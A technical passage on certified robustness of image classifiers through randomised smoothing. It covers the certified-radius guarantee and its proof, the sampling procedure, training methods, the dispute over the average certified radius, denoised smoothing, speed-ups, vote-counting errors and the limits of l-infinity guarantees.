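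The effect of a low-frequency preference also depends on the images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which texture matters more than shape, such as classifying fabrics and tissue samples. Standard networks relied mostly on a few low frequencies, even though the higher ones were more informative, and mild fog cut accuracy by up to 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images improved accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and up to 40% on foggy ones, but barely changed it on CIFAR-10. The study did not test noise training, though it could well strengthen the low-frequency preference that already harms accuracy on texture tasks.

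## Randomised smoothing: using noise at test time as well

Training with noise leaves most classifiers open to attack, because it moves their errors only slightly farther from clean images. Randomised smoothing adds noise both during training and when the classifier is in use, and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. The result of the vote is mathematically guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the input below a certain ℓ2 length.

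Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proved an early guarantee of this kind with inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without exposing individuals' data. They used it to train the first ImageNet classifier with certified robustness. Bai Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the strongest guarantee possible from the vote alone, and most later work uses it.

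### The guarantee

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P[ f(x + δ) = c ], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Let p be the probability of that most common class. If p is above one half, g gives the same answer at every input within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

This distance is the certified radius. The expression is the half-space formula again, with p in place of one minus the error rate in noise. The formula gave only an estimate for an ordinary network, but it gives a guaranteed minimum for the smoothed classifier g, whatever the shape of the base classifier's decision boundary. The guarantee does not cover the base classifier, which may still have errors very close to x.

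A more general version also uses the probability of the second most common class, p₂:

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Replacing p₂ with its largest possible value, 1 − p, gives the simpler formula. The general formula can certify an input even when no class has a majority. With p = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.05, it gives a radius of about 0.7σ, while the simpler formula gives no certified radius.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

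The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B, and an imaginary opponent who designs the base classifier. The opponent must label at least a share p of the noisy copies of x as A, but wants the vote at a shifted input, x + δ, to be B. The opponent therefore looks for a region to label B that contains at most a share 1 − p of the noise around x and as much as possible of the noise around x + δ.

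At any point z, the density of the noise around x + δ divided by the density of the noise around x is

exp( (2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ² )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The opponent does best by choosing the points with the highest ratio, which are all the points beyond a plane at right angles to δ. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests.) The plane lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and after the shift the probability of A is

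Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

That probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p gives A at least this probability, so the guarantee holds for all of them. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the worst-case probability of A is still 87% after a shift of 0.3. It falls to 50% at a shift of 0.58, the certified radius.

No proof that uses only p and σ can give a radius larger than R, because the base classifier could be a half-space. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing changes none of its answers, and R is the exact distance to its boundary. For other classifiers, R can be far smaller than the radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same. Cohen and colleagues constructed an example in which the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere, yet R can be made as close to zero as one likes.

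### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from samples.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for proportions.
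4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius that the limit gives. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because the class that wins a small vote may have won partly by luck, and reusing those votes would overstate p. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius for each image.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies get the candidate class. The lower limit on p is then 0.989 and the certified radius is 0.57, slightly below the 0.58 it would be if p were known to be 0.99. With only 1000 copies, of which 990 agreed, the share would be the same but the radius would fall to about 0.5.

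The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25. The cap rises very slowly with more samples, since a radius of 4σ needs about 220,000 copies in full agreement and 5σ needs about 24 million.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius needs far fewer copies. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds per image. The classifier was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions by changing an image by slightly less than R. The winning class stays the same, but the vote can become too close for a small sample to identify the winner.

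Clipping does not affect the guarantee, because the theorem holds for any base classifier and clipping can be treated as the first step of that classifier.

### Why the base classifier needs noise training

The guarantee also holds for a network trained without noise, but the procedure can then certify almost nothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with and without noise training at σ = 0.5, using a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the procedure classifies correctly with at least the stated radius.

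| Data and training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean images only | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise training | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, clean images only | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, noise training | 56.5% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% |

Without noise training, the CIFAR-10 network did worse than random guessing, partly because abstentions count as errors. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28 and an ImageNet image by about 194, so every vote is a prediction on an image unlike any in the training set.

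Randomised smoothing depends on noise training for nearly all of its result, whereas noise training brings a more limited gain in other uses. The training objective also suits this purpose unusually well, because it raises accuracy on noisy copies of the input, and that accuracy determines the certified radius.

Of the training noise levels that Cohen and colleagues tried, the one they also used for the vote gave the highest certified accuracy. Training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much. σ-overfitting doesn't matter here, because the base classifier only receives inputs at the noise level it was trained on.

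### Certified accuracy and the choice of σ

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at three noise levels and certified each one.

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The main result is 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. This was measured on only 500 images, so sampling error alone is about two percentage points. No other certified method had worked on full-size ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, where comparison was possible, smoothing with a large network certified more images than the strongest rival method at every radius.

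The zeros are due to the cap of 3.8σ on the radius. Below the cap, a larger σ can increase the radius but reduces accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, and even σ = 0.25 lowers that considerably. Doubling σ doubles the radius only if p stays the same. If an image has p = 0.99 at σ = 0.25, its radius grows at σ = 0.5 only if p is still at least 0.88.

Beyond some point, more noise reduces the certified radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes how the region that the smoothed classifier assigns to a class can shrink and eventually vanish as σ grows. In its experiments, the average certified radius rose until σ was between 0.5 and 1.0, then fell. The paper also shows that, for a class region of limited size, the largest certifiable radius falls as the number of dimensions grows.

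Both effects appear with the classifier from an earlier section that is right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius at the clean image grows as 3.8σ, reaching about 0.37 at σ = 0.098. At σ = 0.1 about 1% of copies land outside the ball and the radius falls to 0.24, and at σ = 0.104 most copies land outside and the certificate disappears. In the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 × 224 colour image, the same ball would allow a σ of only about 0.015 and a radius of about 0.06. The certified radius can also be much smaller than the true one. At σ = 0.098 the smoothed classifier would keep its answer for any change shorter than about 1.8, almost five times the certified radius.

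Larger images tolerate more noise because a network can average more of it away. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ and twice the certified radius.

A radius of 0.5 is still a small distance. Within it, an attacker can change a single pixel value by half its range, or 1000 values by about 4/255 each. Brightening every value in a 224 × 224 image by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 length of 19, so these certificates do not cover even mild everyday corruptions.

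### Training methods designed for smoothing

Cohen and colleagues suspected that a training method aimed directly at certified accuracy would beat plain noise training. Several groups soon developed such methods.

- **Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier.** SmoothAdv, from 2019, attacks the vote instead of a single prediction. It averages the network's outputs over several noisy copies, finds a small change to the image that raises the loss of that average, and trains on noisy copies of the changed image.
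- **Consistency.** A method from 2020 adds a term to the loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on several noisy copies of the same image. Stability training compares a noisy copy with the clean image, but smoothing never uses the output on the clean image.
- **Radius maximisation.** MACER, also from 2020, replaces the counted votes with average softmax probabilities, which makes the radius differentiable, and then increases it directly for images that the smoothed classifier already gets right. It needs no attack.
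- **Separate losses for easy and hard images.** CAT-RS, from 2023, estimates how reliably the network classifies noisy copies of each image and chooses the loss accordingly.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that developed FourierMix, compared these methods on CIFAR-10 in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 and the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero.

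| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 0.680 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 0.716 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0.757 |

All four methods did much better than noise training at large radii and worse at radius 0. The pattern on ImageNet was similar, but the gains were smaller. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, noise training certified 37.2% of images and SmoothAdv certified 43.3%.

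Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, prove an upper bound on the test error that holds even when an attacker changes each input within a certified radius. Their classifier averages over random changes to both the weights and the inputs. The bound and the radius both depend on how much each layer can stretch its input, so their noise training includes a regulariser that limits this stretching and takes little compute.

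### The dispute over the average certified radius

Most of these papers base their claim of progress on a higher average certified radius. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on general smoothing methods published at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of the papers customised the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based that claim only on the average radius.

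They object that the average radius rewards improvement on images that are already easy. If p is the share of an image's noisy copies that are classified correctly, then at σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to the image's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An image contributes nothing while p is below one half, so small improvements there don't count. An extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class, which is right on half of a balanced two-class test set. With 100,000 samples at σ = 1, its average radius is about 1.9, while a classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image can't exceed 1.28.

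The ranking can depend on the number of samples. In the same example, the constant classifier scores higher with 50 samples, lower with 100 and higher again with 200.

The training methods seem to have come to favour easy images as well. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly easy and hard images influence the weights during training at σ = 0.5. An easy image had 0.45 times the influence of a hard one in noise training and 4.28 times in CAT-RS. They then changed noise training to favour easy images explicitly. The new method dropped images that the network rarely classified correctly under noise, sampled the easiest ones more often, and searched for noise of the same length that would fool the network. It reached an average radius of 0.760, slightly better than CAT-RS, but accuracy at radius 0 fell to 59.3%.

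As a replacement, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ, and publishing the full distribution of p, which allows comparisons at any number of samples. Their table gives the best certified accuracy at each radius for σ between 0.25 and 1.

| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
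| Noise training | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |

On this fairer measure, CAT-RS still does better at every radius above zero, by 1.4 points at 0.25 and by almost 15 at 1.0. The progress at moderate and large radii is real, although the average radius exaggerates the overall gain and hides which inputs do worse as a result.

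### Putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

The base classifier f can consist of more than one network. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of a classifier trained only on clean images. Each noisy copy passes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the vote proceeds as before. The theorem applies without a new proof because the two networks together serve as f.

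The certificate covers every possible change to the input within the radius, so it holds even against attacks on the denoiser and classifier as one system. Gu and Rigazio's early denoisers were vulnerable to such attacks.

The approach lets people certify a large pretrained classifier without retraining it. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise from pictures, as the denoiser. Combining it with a strong pretrained classifier, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, against 49% for the noise-trained ResNet-50. Some of that gain comes from the better classifier, which had also learned from far more data. The method still requires training on Gaussian noise, but for the denoiser instead of the classifier.

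### The cost of sampling

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying the 50,000 validation images at that rate would take more than 1500 hours. The running time matters most for small devices. Even with a small network, Lin and colleagues needed 691 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

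The safest way to save time is to stop sampling once the count is enough to decide the result. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues, a 2024 method that does this took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 25 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 124. Certified accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point at nearly every radius.

Other methods avoid sampling when the classifier is in use, but their results need more careful interpretation. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the vote counts. For about 19 to 23% of test images, its predicted radius was larger than the one from sampling, by 27 to 37% on average, so its radii are estimates rather than guarantees.

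*RRISE* corrects such errors with a calibration step. It compares the second network's predictions with sampled votes on a separate set of images, then subtracts a safety margin large enough to cover nearly all the overestimates. One pass through the network then gives the radius. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of full sampling, and the method saves computation overall after about 100,000 images.

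Park and colleagues' method, however, gives a different guarantee. The sampling procedure is right with 99.9% probability for any single image, wherever it came from. Their margin holds with high probability only for images drawn from the same source as the calibration set, which excludes images an attacker has altered.

Lin and colleagues run the network once on the clean image instead of taking votes over noisy copies. They approximate the effect of noise with a linear expansion and sample from the resulting distribution of class probabilities. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, they report certified accuracy of 81.1% at radius 0.5 and σ = 0.5, about twice that of standard smoothing with noise training.

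Those figures can't be valid certificates for the smoothed classifier. In the same comparison, sampling the votes of a network trained only on clean images gives the correct class a provable majority on 8.4% of the test images, while the calculation gives it a majority on 85.4%. So on most images the calculation puts p above one half where sampling finds no provable majority. The likely cause is the linear expansion, which assumes much weaker noise than σ = 0.5.

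### Counting the votes correctly

Even with real votes, a small change to the counting can break the guarantee, such as discarding noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show why in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. Suppose the filter discards 90% of the copies, and 90% of the kept copies are labelled A. The reported p is 0.9, but only 9% of all the noisy copies are both kept and labelled A, and the proof applies to that 9%. The share of A among the kept copies can change much faster as the input moves, because the number of kept copies changes too.

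In a one-dimensional example, they compute a radius of 0.19 from the surviving votes, although the label changes only 0.1 from the input. They also tested a published confidence filter and found label changes inside the radii computed this way. Their remedy keeps the filter and its answers but counts discarded copies in the total, which gives a radius of exactly 0.1 in the one-dimensional example. Clipping the pixel values does not cause this problem, because it changes the copies without removing any.

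The general formula, with the second most common class, needs an upper limit on the probability of every rival class, and each limit has some chance of being wrong. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, report that earlier papers divided the allowed 0.1% risk incorrectly, and give a counterexample. Dividing it equally over ImageNet's 1000 classes is valid, but leaves one in a million for each class and makes the limits loose. They instead use a small first sample to merge unlikely classes into one group, so that the risk is divided among only a few groups. This keeps the guarantee valid and increases the certified radii. They conclude that better intervals explain only part of the difference between certified radii and the larger distances at which attacks succeed.

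### Weak guarantees under an ℓ∞ limit

A certified ℓ2 radius also guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes, but the guarantee is weak for large images. Changing each of d pixel values by ε gives a change with ℓ2 length ε√d, so a radius of R covers only ℓ∞ changes smaller than R/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to about 0.33/255, a third of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

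Guaranteeing robustness on such an image to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the usual limit, would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 noise samples, that radius requires σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white. On CIFAR-10 the required radius is 1.74. At σ = 1 and a radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues found certified accuracies of 9.2% for noise training and 22.0% for CAT-RS.

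Several groups have proved that this barrier is inherent in the standard method of certification. In principle, the σ that images tolerate could grow with resolution, enough to keep the ℓ∞ guarantee constant. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that, in practice, certified ℓ2 radii are similar for small and large images, so the ℓ∞ guarantee shrinks as images grow.

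Li and colleagues partly overcome the barrier by measuring more than p. They take a second vote over noisy copies that lie unusually close to the image. If the network classifies nearly all of these correctly, its errors must lie farther out, which rules out many of the half-spaces that limit the ordinary proof. This happens in the ball example, where the ordinary formula certified 0.37 and the true distance was about 1.8.

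Li and colleagues prove that, with a modified noise distribution and enough dimensions, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d. This gives an ℓ∞ guarantee of 0.02σ at any resolution, or about 2.6/255 for σ = 0.5. The proof requires the network to make no errors on a fixed share of the noise closest to the image. They found that a well-trained ImageNet network may satisfy this for a significant portion of inputs, but no finite sample can confirm an error rate of zero. With the usual 100,000 samples, their method still certified larger radii than the standard one on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.
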